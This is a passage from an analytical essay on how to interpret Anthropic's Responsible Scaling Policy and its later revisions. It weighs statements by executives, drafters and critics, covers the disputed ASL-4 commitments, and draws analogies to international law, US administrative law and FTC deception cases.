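Before he led the work on version 3.0, Karnofsky clearly believed in revising early attempts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published in December 2024, he argued that early release and iteration might be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough (Karnofsky 2024). His earlier Carnegie paper described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", which could suggest that the commitments themselves might be abandoned, as prototypes sometimes are. But in that paper he said it was the tests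 and safeguards that might soon look ill-conceived, and a company could replace those while keeping the if-then structure.

The bigger problem with his reply is that he is reporting what he would have said if asked. Anthropic published a prediction in 2023 that most changes would be incremental. That is better evidence of what the company meant than the unpublished expectations of someone who didn't work there. Karnofsky also says that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design if he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonorable. Readers in 2023 could see the ambitious design, but they couldn't see that one of the people behind the idea supported it partly because he expected it to be easy to change.

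### Recorded and recalled purposes

A purpose that someone wrote down when a policy came out is better evidence than one they recall later, because they may remember their aims to fit what they have since decided. For a similar reason, American courts usually give little weight to what legislators say about a law after passing it.

Karnofsky wrote his list of goals more than two years after the first RSP, in a post defending a change he had led. Two of the goals, a testbed for regulation and pressure to build safeguards, also appear in METR's 2023 introduction, so readers don't need to rely on his memory for those. The early documents are compatible with his claim that a voluntary pause was never a major part of the hope for RSPs, and the escape clause gives it some support, but METR didn't tell readers in 2023 that pausing was a minor part of the plan.

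In a footnote, Karnofsky acknowledges that people tell different stories about what changed. He thinks this is consistent with people having had "different understandings of the goals" when Anthropic adopted the first policy. He gives his own account, refers readers to Anthropic's post for the leadership's account, and believes both are honest.

The accounts differ. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by describing a collective action problem. Karnofsky didn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and said the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. Hubinger emphasized that the original plan had depended on regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Karnofsky was also disappointed about regulation, but said that this disappointment wasn't new and hadn't prompted the change.

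If people close to the policy had different goals for it, anyone interpreting it by its purpose has to choose whose goal to use, and a company will be tempted to choose the one that suits its current plans. In 2023, the public had only the policy and what people were saying about it.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, acknowledged this difficulty in the same discussion. She thought METR's broad theory of how it would do good had been fairly constant, but said her memory was not great and she wouldn't be surprised if she had once emphasized conditional commitments more. METR's 2023 introduction suggests that the organization did emphasize them more then. It discusses conditional pauses throughout, while her 2026 summary of METR's strategy is about measuring how dangerous AI systems are and explaining the results.

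## Whose statements count as the company's

Holden Karnofsky, Evan Hubinger and Anthropic's official announcement each explained the February 2026 revision differently. All three explanations came from inside the company, so anyone citing "what Anthropic said" has to decide which of them count as the company's.

People who think only the policy's text is binding would let almost no one's statements settle its meaning, though they might accept an official statement about an ambiguous phrase. People who hold Anthropic to what it said at launch count statements by anyone the company chose to explain the policy, and some also count statements by ordinary employees. People who interpret the policy by its purpose rely on what its designers said, wherever they worked.

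Part of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a company must answer for a statement with whether the speaker knew what the policy meant. Suppose the chief executive of Norwick, the invented AI company, has only skimmed its water-utility rule and tells a conference that the filters will stop every dangerous request. The engineer who wrote the rule tells a friend that "reliably" meant stopping 99 requests in 100. Norwick must answer for what its chief executive said, but the engineer's remark is better evidence of what the drafters meant.

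Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit an employee's remark against their employer if the employee made it while employed there and it concerned their work, even if the employer never authorized it. Admitting the remark doesn't oblige the employer to do what the employee said.

### What makes a speaker count

The authority to speak for a company usually comes with the job. A chief executive can do so on most subjects, and a spokesperson on some. But a company can also lend authority to someone junior, for example by sending an engineer to brief a regulator. Similarly, under American agency law, a company may have to honor a promise it never authorized if its own conduct, not just the employee's confident manner, gave the listener good reason to think the employee could make it.

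Helping to draft a policy makes a speaker better informed, but it doesn't give them authority to speak for the company. "Involved in drafting" can mean anything from writing the first version to commenting on an appendix. Even the main author can report only what they meant, and the board that approved the text may have understood it differently.

Private remarks may be franker, but public statements are easier to attribute to the company, because other people can check their wording and the speaker's colleagues can correct them.

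A disclaimer removes most of a statement's authority, but it doesn't make the speaker less informed. If Norwick's engineer writes "these are my own views" and then explains what "reliably" meant in the draft, the explanation is still useful. The disclaimer is less convincing if the engineer also tells the utilities what Norwick has promised them and scolds them for doubting it.

A vague statement can't prove much about what a policy meant. Someone deciding whether a trial with a hundred customers counts as a release could use "The filters go on before the first outside customer gets access", but not "We take water safety very seriously".

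Finally, a company can adopt a statement by not correcting it, but only if someone with authority knew about it, could see that people were taking it seriously, and had time to respond. Norwick's silence about a comment on page nine of a forum thread means very little, though it would mean much more if a utility had sent the comment to the chief executive and asked whether it was right.

### How courts treat official speakers

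Courts have faced this problem with governments. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop it from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The next year, French leaders began to say that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The president's office issued a communiqué in June, and President Giscard d'Estaing repeated the point at a press conference in July. Over the next three months, the defense minister and the foreign minister made similar statements on television, at the United Nations and to the press. France signed no commitment to stop and refused to appear in court.

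In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the court decided that these statements bound France. It held that a state can bind itself by speaking publicly if it intends to, even if nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return. The president's statements mattered most because of his office. His ministers' statements counted because they were acting under his authority, and the court treated all the statements as a single whole. It also refused to assume that France had kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

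The court saw a danger in this approach and said it would narrowly interpret any statement that limited a state's freedom to act. Australia's own lawyers had argued that the president's words were not a firm undertaking, and some scholars have since doubted that France intended to bind itself.

A later case, *Frontier Dispute* (1986), limits the principle. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would comply with a commission's ruling even if it put the border through Mali's capital. A chamber of the same court held that this statement did not bind Mali, because Mali and its neighbor could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. France, by contrast, had addressed the whole world and had no single partner to sign with. Anthropic's position in 2023 was more like France's, since it was making a promise to the public. But these cases concern states, so they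 support only an analogy.

American courts apply a stricter test when a federal agency interprets its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran seeking backdated disability benefits disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs read the word "relevant" in one of its rules. The Supreme Court kept the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule, but limited it. Among other things, the reading must be the agency's official position, issued by the people and through the channels that normally make its policy.

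Justice Elena Kagan's opinion cited earlier cases in which courts had deferred to staff memoranda that an agency published officially, even though its head had never approved them. In other cases it cited, courts had refused to rely on a mid-level official's speech, an informal memo about a phone call between employees, and guides that the agency had said were not authoritative.

Hubinger's comments are a bit like the disclaimed guides, and Oliver Habryka's memories of talking to Anthropic employees are like the memo about the phone call. Neither would qualify as an official interpretation under *Kisor*, but remarks that fail that test can still have some value as evidence. Courts use the test to decide when to defer to an agency's reading of its own rules. Habryka is using employees' statements against their employer, so there is less reason to fear that someone made them up to suit the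 company.

### Amodei

Dario Amodei does well on nearly all of these tests. He was chief executive, he was speaking to governments about the policy, and he didn't present his remarks as personal opinions. Anthropic published the full text. He also described his part in the drafting in unusual detail. He said he had written several drafts, devised the safety levels, and spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. He said this had shown employees that the leadership was "firmly committed to responsible scaling".

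So Anthropic can't plausibly treat Amodei's account of the policy's if-then structure as one employee's view. If *Nuclear Tests* applied to companies, this speech would be the obvious counterpart to the French president's press conference. A court would still have to decide whether Amodei intended to bind Anthropic or only to describe a policy that the company could amend.

Amodei's description of the policy is imprecise. He told the governments that an ASL-3 model on release "must never produce" information that increases the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attack, even when experts try to extract it. The policy's narrower test was whether experts could extract enough to significantly enable a catastrophe. Someone deciding whether a particular model passed should use the policy's wording.

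Critics who rely on the chief executive's authority also have to accept the parts of his remarks that help Anthropic, such as his description of the policy as a first attempt. On a podcast on 6 October 2023, while explaining the RSP, he called simply pausing AI development an "extreme position" that didn't make much sense to him, though he had some sympathy for it. He was talking about stopping indefinitely or for a fixed period, so the remark doesn't contradict a promise to pause under certain conditions. But it was a public warning, less than three weeks after the launch, that he did not favor pauses in general.

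### Hubinger's disputed comment

The employee statement that critics quote most often is a comment Hubinger posted in late October 2023 on Karnofsky's essay *We're Not Ready*. A commenter named Akash had praised Karnofsky for saying clearly that regulation was necessary. He then complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear "under what conditions it would actually pause", for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. He gave the company some credit for promising to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to improve its security before training more dangerous models, but he considered these promises close to the least he could have expected.

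Hubinger replied that Akash clearly hadn't read the policy. He quoted its sentence on pausing, its promise to protect model weights from theft, its requirement for expert testing and its definition of ASL-3. The accusation was unfair, since Akash had just described two of the policy's rules, but Hubinger had shown that the text did contain conditions. When he posted the same reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader agreed that the conditions were clearer than Akash had suggested, but thought only one of the quoted passages was specific, and noticed that none explained how long a pause would last.

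Habryka quoted Hubinger in 2026 as an example of Anthropic staff routinely dismissing people's doubts. Zvi, who reprinted the quotation, thought Hubinger was attacking anyone who questioned whether the policy amounted to strong commitments.

Habryka said that he was quoting from several comments, and he marked the gaps, but one gap leaves out an important sentence. In 2023, Hubinger had written that he thought the policy's conditions and safeguards were "insufficient to prevent AI existential risk", but that it was false to say the policy didn't make them clear. Habryka's version also takes a line from later in the thread, about the security conditions being able to trigger a pause on their own, and puts it before Hubinger's complaint about "lazy takes", which originally ended his first reply to Akash.

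In 2026, Hubinger defended his comment by saying he had been talking about what conditions the policy set, not whether Anthropic could change them. The missing sentence partly supports this, because it shows that he was already distinguishing how clear the conditions were from how good they were. He didn't invent a narrow reading of his comment after the policy changed. But he was conceding that the safeguards might be too weak, not warning that Anthropic might remove them.

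The rest of the thread is less helpful to Hubinger. Habryka had objected that the security conditions were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. Hubinger then went from describing the text to describing the company's obligations, writing that Anthropic "has already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances". This quotation supports Habryka better than the one about lazy takes because it is directly about commitment.

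Another reader pointed out that a promise to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment might let Anthropic delay a release and keep scaling. Hubinger answered that scaling and deployment had separate commitments, each with its own triggers. This may be the most valuable launch-time explanation in the thread, because someone who had helped draft the policy publicly rejected a specific loophole less than three months after its publication. His reading also fits the text, so it doesn't depend on his authority.

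Hubinger was more candid about the policy's limits with Habryka than he had been with Akash. He agreed that the policy was a relatively weak commitment to pausing, since Anthropic could always meet the security conditions with enough time and effort. He also agreed that a lot depended on ASL-4, which the company hadn't defined yet. Anyone who reads only the 2026 quotation would think he had dismissed all criticism.

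Drake Thomas, Hubinger's colleague, thought Habryka had taken the comment out of context. Thomas thought Hubinger "wasn't really claiming anything in particular" about how strong the commitments were, so the comment was a bad example of employees using the policy to dismiss critics. That seems right about Hubinger's first reply but not about the whole thread, in which he insisted that Anthropic had committed to something.

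Habryka's best answer is that Akash had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, so from the start the question was about the company's behavior. He also says that the worry about revision was part of the conversation. But in that exchange he argued that the conditions were too easy to meet, and he and Hubinger did not discuss what would happen if Anthropic deleted them. The thread therefore shows that Hubinger believed there was a commitment and was rude to someone who doubted it, but not that he promised it would last.

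Habryka also gave the comments to Claude, Anthropic's own model, and its response described Hubinger's defense as "a narrow technical dodge". A model's response in 2026 isn't evidence of how people understood the comment in 2023.

Hubinger's exchange with Akash is good evidence of how one of the drafters understood the policy, but weak evidence of Anthropic's official position. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the policy, though he hadn't said how much he contributed. He warned under a different post that his thoughts did not necessarily represent Anthropic's, so someone who read only the exchange wouldn't have seen the warning. Zac Hatfield-Dodds marked his agreement, but he was also an individual employee.

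Zvi asks whether Hubinger and others who talked this way had a false impression themselves. Habryka doubts it, because "they drafted the RSP" and were senior enough that it is unclear who could have deceived them. But a drafter could have misjudged how the leadership would behave under pressure two years later, and knowing what the text means doesn't help much in predicting that.

### The market as evidence of sincerity

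Some evidence suggests that Hubinger believed what he was saying. He told Habryka there was a reasonable chance the security commitments would lead Anthropic to pause, and he came up with the idea for their prediction market. The market was on whether Anthropic's RSP security commitments, as of October 28, 2023, would cause it to stop scaling for a month or more. He and Habryka would judge the result together, and if they disagreed, the decision would pass to a list of five other people, including Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

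Someone who thought the commitment was empty would have had little reason to propose a public test and share the judging with a critic. Hubinger also asked Habryka not to settle the market as a "no" until Anthropic reached ASL-4, which gave his prediction more time to come true. The market used play money, however, so he wasn't risking any real money. He also said he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause, and an unannounced one would have made the market harder to judge.

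One trader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. The market's creator answered that stricter replacements would count as a "yes", but replacements that weren't clearly stronger would count as a "no", since the old commitments "did indeed not really matter". So people considered a revision while setting the terms of the bet, and they treated a weaker policy as a failure of the original commitment. The creator set these rules for the market, and Anthropic had no part in them.

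### Private assurances about the frontier

Before Anthropic had an RSP, many people in AI safety believed it had promised not to push the frontier of capabilities, meaning it wouldn't release models more capable than everyone else's. This belief came partly from private conversations with Amodei. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to him in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, thought Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

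In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than competing models. People who had believed in the promise accused the company of breaking it, but they couldn't produce the promise itself. Some defenders argued that Claude 3 was only about as good as models OpenAI had released the year before, so it hadn't meaningfully advanced anything. Nobody could test that argument without knowing whether Amodei had used the word "meaningfully" or Moskovitz had added it.

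Hubinger said he had talked regularly to senior Anthropic staff before joining and had never heard any of them say this. He recalled hearing the idea only once, secondhand, from someone outside the company. He attributed the belief to an honest miscommunication and to distortion as people passed it on. Another commenter replied that a different employee had confirmed that the idea was widespread in 2022, and privately sent Hubinger that employee's exact words. Hubinger read them and thought they referred to general thinking about strategy, which he said had never been a commitment. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the employee didn't want the words quoted publicly.

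Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other companies, which is suggestive but isn't a promise. In a leaked pitch to investors, however, the company predicted that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. Gwern thought the two statements were compatible, because a company could keep its best models to itself and still have an unbeatable lead.

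This episode is useful because the speaker's authority is not in doubt. Amodei was the chief executive, and he was explaining his own strategy to people who mattered to the company. His assurance is still weak evidence, because his listeners reported their impressions rather than his words. An assurance from an unnamed employee is weaker still, because readers can't check the person's job or whether they had anything to do with the policy.

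Habryka accepts much of this. In an exchange Zvi reproduces, Habryka calls the evidence about the frontier "largely private" and ambiguous to outsiders, but argues that for the RSP "we have great receipts". He is right that the RSP is different, because people can compare what they remember hearing with a published text, but that doesn't make every memory of a conversation about the RSP strong evidence.

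Hubinger's public writing after the Claude 3 release gives some support to Habryka's account of his private conversations with employees. Hubinger contrasted Anthropic's earlier, "more amorphous" strategy with the RSP, and said that the company would now "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". Habryka says employees told him something similar, that the old promise was vague but the RSP was explicit. Hubinger wrote this about six months after the policy's launch, so it is a later explanation, and it doesn't show what any other employee told Habryka.

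Anthropic's silence mattered more once the argument was public. A company can't correct every impression people take from private meetings, but in March 2024 people were openly asking Anthropic whether it intended to push the frontier. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out that June, one critic complained that the company still hadn't clarified this. Zvi, who had believed in the promise himself, argues that Anthropic should at least have known how many people shared that belief, and says it did know that they were making major life decisions because of it. It is fair to criticize Anthropic's candor for its failure to answer, but silence can't take the place of an explicit promise.

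### Keeping copies

Moskovitz's public remark about the frontier is no longer where he posted it. Someone who saw it before it was taken down quoted a related statement by Gwern, and others have since repeated parts of the story, sometimes without making clear who wrote what. A dated copy of the original page would have prevented this confusion.

The simplest protection against later edits or deletion is to save a statement with an independent service, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, on the day it appears. The service stores the page with its address and the time of capture, so anyone can check what it originally said. This is more reliable than a screenshot, which the person who took it could have altered, and it doesn't depend on the company keeping its old pages online. A saved copy is useful even when nobody is acting in bad faith, as with METR's introduction to RSPs,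 whose original opening survives in a forum copy.

A copy of a comment should include the whole thread, as the dispute over Hubinger's reply shows. It should also be kept somewhere that nobody in the dispute controls. Habryka runs LessWrong, which hosts much of the evidence against Anthropic. Nobody has accused him of tampering with it, but with an outside copy, readers don't have to trust him. Hubinger habitually posts the same reply on two forums, so in this case readers can check one version against the other.

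Automatic captures in web archives often miss comments that load separately from the main page, and website owners can block captures or ask for their removal. A capture shows a page at only one moment, so a copy from November can't prove what a post contained in September. With copies from both months, a reader can at least tell whether the wording differs between them.

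## When the announcement promises more than the policy

In 2023 Anthropic defined its safety levels only up to ASL-3, and it promised to do some work on ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It described this work differently in its announcement than in its policy. The promise is a useful test case because anyone can check what Anthropic had finished by May 2025, when it first used its ASL-3 protections.

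Suppose Norwick, the invented AI company, has designed filters for a model that can break into a water utility, but has no plan for one that can shut down a national power grid. It promises to deal with the grid threat before it trains the water-utility model. If Norwick means only that it will write a test, its engineers will find out when a model threatens the grid but will still have to work out how to respond. If it means that it will also write down the protections, the engineers can start building them earlier, and outsiders can judge in advance whether the protections look strong enough.

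### What Anthropic said about ASL-4

Anthropic stated the promise in four places in the policy text and again in the announcement that day. Dario Amodei repeated it at the UK's AI Safety Summit about six weeks later.

| Where (2023) | Wording | What had to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text, page 3 | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | A definition of ASL-4 |
| Policy text, list of commitments on page 4 | "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Tests |
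| Policy text, overview of the levels on page 4 | "Capabilities and warning sign evaluations defined before training ASL-3 models" | A definition of the capabilities, and tests |
| Policy text, ASL-3 requirements on page 8 | "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" | A definition of the capabilities, and tests |
| Announcement post | The ASL-4 measures do not exist yet, but "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3" | Safeguards |
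| Amodei, summit remarks | ASL-4 "must be rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached" | A rigorous definition of ASL-4 |

In the announcement, "measures" has to mean safeguards. Anthropic had just used "ASL-2 measures" for its current safety and security standards, and "ASL-3 measures" for stricter security and a limit on deployment. It added that the ASL-4 measures might depend on unsolved research, such as showing from a model's inner workings that it was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. Such a demonstration is a way to establish that a model is safe, not a test for dangerous abilities.

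Amodei didn't explain what a rigorous definition would contain. But he had told the same audience that each level had an if-then structure, with dangerous capabilities as the condition and safeguards as the response. A level that specified no safeguards would hardly be rigorously defined.

### What the promise could mean

At a minimum, Anthropic was promising to decide which capabilities would put a model in ASL-4. It could also have been promising to develop tests to detect when a model was getting close to that level. At most, it was promising to do both and to write the safeguards as well.

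The capabilities alone can't be enough, because Anthropic mentioned tests in all three of the policy's specific passages. The question is whether the promise also includes safeguards.

The policy's structure favors reading the commitment as one to define tests. On page 3, Anthropic introduced what it called "iterative commitments", and on page 4 it listed an "ASL-4 iterative commitment", which was to define evaluations. The second passage seems to explain the first. In the overview of the levels, Anthropic listed capabilities, containment measures and deployment measures for ASL-3, but for ASL-4 it wrote one line, about capabilities and tests.

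Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the safeguards would come later. On page 8, it wrote that it would have to pause training if it detected signs of ASL-4 before the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic might have written those safeguards but not yet built them, so this rule doesn't prove that they could still be unwritten. There is stronger evidence in another rule, which said that if a model came close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. Anthropic could hardly have detected that a model was close to ASL-4 without a description of the capabilities and some tests, so if part of the definition was still missing, it was presumably the safeguards.

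However, the same rule supports the other side on a narrower point, because it shows that Anthropic sometimes used "defined" to cover safeguards. Anthropic also wrote on page 3 that it would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 "now" and ASL-4 later. Its definitions of ASL-2 and ASL-3 in that document included safeguards, so a reader would naturally expect the definition of ASL-4 to include them too. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a term like ASL-3 referred primarily to "a specific set of safety measures", and only informally to a model. Read literally, a promise to define ASL-4 would then be mainly a promise to define safeguards.

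A reader with only the policy text should probably conclude that Anthropic had promised tests. Three specific passages support this reading, and one of them is a requirement the company had to meet before training an ASL-3 model. But the wording on page 3 and the footnote could lead someone to expect more than that, even without reading the announcement.

The deadline is uncertain too. In the specific passages, Anthropic had to finish before it continued training a model that had triggered its ASL-3 tests. It had designed those tests to trigger early, so the deadline would fall before a model had ASL-3 capabilities. In the general passage and the announcement, the deadline was "reaching" ASL-3, which could mean building a model with ASL-3 capabilities or adopting the safeguards for one.

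### The revisions of October 2024 and March 2025

In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4 safeguards. It promised to add these thresholds to the policy and to check any model that had passed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. The new version moved the deadline for setting them from training to deployment, and did not require Anthropic to have written the ASL-4 safeguards by then.

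Anthropic mentioned neither point in its changelog of what it considered the most notable changes. It did explain why it no longer relied on tests specified in advance. It said such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed so often that getting the board's approval beforehand was impractical. This is a sensible reason to revise tests, but it also made it harder to keep a promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time.

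Anthropic openly dropped that promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the evaluations for each ASL before it had models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so organizing them by level added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

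The same version contained the thresholds that Anthropic had promised in October. One, called CBRN-4, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could help a team with the skills of new biology PhDs nearly match a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards and planned to say more about what these involved "in a future update".

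Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research into two. AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic later found hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.6, required ASL-3 security. AI R&D-5, the ability to fit two years' growth in effective compute into one year, required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35 times a year, so two years' growth would be roughly 1,000 times (35 × 35).

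In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. The 2023 announcement had made the ASL-4 safeguards due before Anthropic reached ASL-3, but the company could now wait until just before it trained a model that needed them.

Anthropic later explained the old promise in the March changelog too, describing what it was giving up as a commitment to define "evaluations". That description fits the specific passages of the 2023 policy, but it omits the announcement's promise to write safeguards. A reader who had taken that promise seriously could have read both changelogs without learning that the company no longer planned to keep it.

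### What existed in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, less than eight weeks after dropping the promise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing, says the company could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks and was therefore applying the protections as a precaution. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards.

So Anthropic had done some ASL-4 work. It had defined the relevant capabilities in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May and kept the thresholds from March. The biological tests it reported for Opus 4 included "ASL-4 expert red teaming", in which specialists question the model to look for dangerous abilities.

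The 2023 policy indicates how detailed such tests had to be. For ASL-3 autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as building a simple computer worm. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered a warning if it passed at least half the tasks. But Anthropic published no tests for biological weapons, saying it was still developing those tests with experts. It would be unfair to insist that the policy itself had to contain the ASL-4 tests when it did not contain all the ASL-3 tests.

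The ASL-4 safeguards were mostly missing from Anthropic's policy. The company had briefly described the security standard as protection against the theft of model weights by "state-level adversaries". The glossary in version 2.2 had entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but none for ASL-4.

One part of the ASL-4 safeguards did exist under another name. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would require an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. In March 2025, it required an affirmative case for AI R&D-4 and said what the case should cover, including evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment. But this requirement dealt with models pursuing goals of their own, and Anthropic had published nothing comparable on how to stop people from misusing an ASL-4 model.

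Anthropic kept the promise by the end of March 2025 if it was only to define capabilities. If the promise also covered tests, Anthropic probably kept most of it by the time it released Opus 4, even though it had formally withdrawn the promise. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic met the original deadline. It trained Opus 4 partly on web pages from as late as March 2025 and tested several versions during training, but the public record doesn't show whether the ASL-4 tests were ready before one of those versions would have triggered the old ASL-3 warning.

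If the promise included safeguards, as the announcement said, Anthropic did not keep it. The company's best defense would be that it hadn't reached ASL-3. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required those protections. But the promise was meant to ensure early preparation, and according to the 2023 footnote, ASL-3 primarily meant the safety measures, which Anthropic had now adopted. It would be strange if a company could delay preparing for ASL-4 by remaining unsure whether its models belonged in ASL-3.

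Anthropic never wrote a full ASL-4 standard under the old system. Version 2.2 stayed in force until February 2026, when the company removed both the pause commitment and the safety levels for future models. Williams and Freund say the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards that went with them. That is a fair description of ASL-3, but the safeguards for ASL-4 were still largely a plan.

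### The accusation of a quiet retreat

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of abandoning one of its earliest promises. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete, he quoted the sentence on page 3 of the 2023 policy and argued that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

Anthropic's answer changed during the day. A spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. After he published the article, the company said that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response to the article but pointed out that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the current policy did not describe in detail.

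When a forum user repeated Lovely's charge, Hubinger made Anthropic's second point more forcefully. He replied "This is false" and named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the company's ASL-4 thresholds. He wrote that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before releasing it and had published the results. The user withdrew the charge and apologized.

Hubinger was right about CBRN-4, but the policy did not treat AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold in the same way. It required ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4, when a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and reserved ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5. The mistake may not have affected the result, since a model that can't do a junior researcher's job is unlikely to double the pace of AI progress. Hubinger was again speaking for himself, not the company.

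The first answer, about October 2024, is less convincing. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment, which implies that it had considered the commitment in force until then, even though a company can replace a policy and fairly call the old one outdated. The October 2024 change in how the levels worked doesn't help much either. Anthropic redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards only, so a promise to define ASL-4 would be a promise to define safeguards, which the company had not written.

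Lovely's word "quietly" is partly fair. Anthropic had announced the change and explained its reasons on the last page of version 2.1, seven weeks before the release, but the summary on its website did not clearly mention the removal. Obsolete later corrected the article to say that a document linked from the same page discussed it. A reader commented that Lovely should explain that Anthropic had replaced the old commitment with a new one.

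Neither Lovely's article nor Anthropic's answers to it mentioned the announcement's sentence about writing ASL-4 measures. Lovely relied on the policy text, whose wording was open to dispute, and Anthropic could answer by pointing to its thresholds. That answer would have been much harder to give to someone quoting the announcement.

### Putting the text first

International law's rules for interpreting agreements between states rank the text of an agreement above explanations of it (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 1969, Articles 31 and 32).

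Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text and any document that one side made when concluding the treaty, if the other sides accepted it as related. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and later conduct that shows they agree about the meaning.

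Article 32 covers supplementary material, such as drafts, records of the negotiations and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use this material to confirm the meaning found under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or produces a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. Article 32 therefore gives earlier statements a lower rank, while the parol evidence rule in contract law can exclude them altogether.

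The RSP had no other parties who could accept the announcement as part of its context, so the announcement fits best under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, as part of the circumstances in which Anthropic adopted the policy. Amodei's unpublished drafts would be preparatory material in the strict sense. His speech came afterwards, and although he is chief executive, one side's later statement carries little weight under the Convention unless the other parties agree with it.

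This method starts with the policy's specific passages, where Anthropic promised capability definitions and tests. These promises fit the policy's purpose. Anthropic wrote that it always wanted to have "a set of safety guardrails" governing the training and deployment of its next model. Tests that would force a pause at the first signs of ASL-4 are such a guardrail, even if nobody has yet written the safeguards that would end the pause. A promise that stops at tests is not absurd, although having the safeguards too would have been better.

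If the interpreter thinks the text is clear enough, the announcement can't override their reading of it, though its failure to confirm that reading should prompt a second look at the text. Anthropic then promised tests and more or less delivered them.

The result changes if the interpreter considers the text ambiguous, and the sentence on page 3 and the footnote about safety measures are reasonable grounds for thinking so. Article 32 then allows the interpreter to use the announcement to settle the question in favor of safeguards. The weight of the announcement therefore depends almost entirely on how unclear the interpreter first judges the policy to be, and careful readers could disagree about that. The view that the three specific passages resolve the ambiguity is stronger, but not by a wide margin.

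### Holding the company to each statement

Under American consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC considers the overall impression and doesn't need to show that the company meant to mislead. Accurate small print may not make up for a misleading headline.

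The Commission has applied this approach to pages that most companies would consider minor. In 2012 it brought a case against Google over a help page for users of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told these users that Safari's default settings had the same effect as opting out of its advertising cookies, the small files it used to track people between websites. In fact, Google had used an exception in Safari's settings to place a temporary cookie, which then let its tracking cookies through.

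The Commission charged Google with violating a 2011 order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability. It objected that the page dated from 2009, before the order and before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. That was a poor excuse, because Google was still giving users false information on the page.

The 2014 case against Snapchat is closer to Anthropic's situation because it involved an FAQ. Snapchat let people send photos and videos that were supposed to vanish after a few seconds. In its FAQ, the company answered a question about whether there was any way to view an image after the time ran out with "No, snaps disappear after the timer runs out." But recipients could save snaps with other apps, or find some of the videos by connecting a phone to a computer. Snapchat's privacy policy had warned that the company could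 not guarantee deletion in every case, but the Commission still treated the FAQ and similar claims as deceptive. Snapchat settled without paying a fine and accepted 20 years of independent privacy monitoring.

Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling that a help page or FAQ counts as a separate promise. But the cases show that the Commission looked at what each page told people and didn't treat the formal policy as the only statement that mattered.

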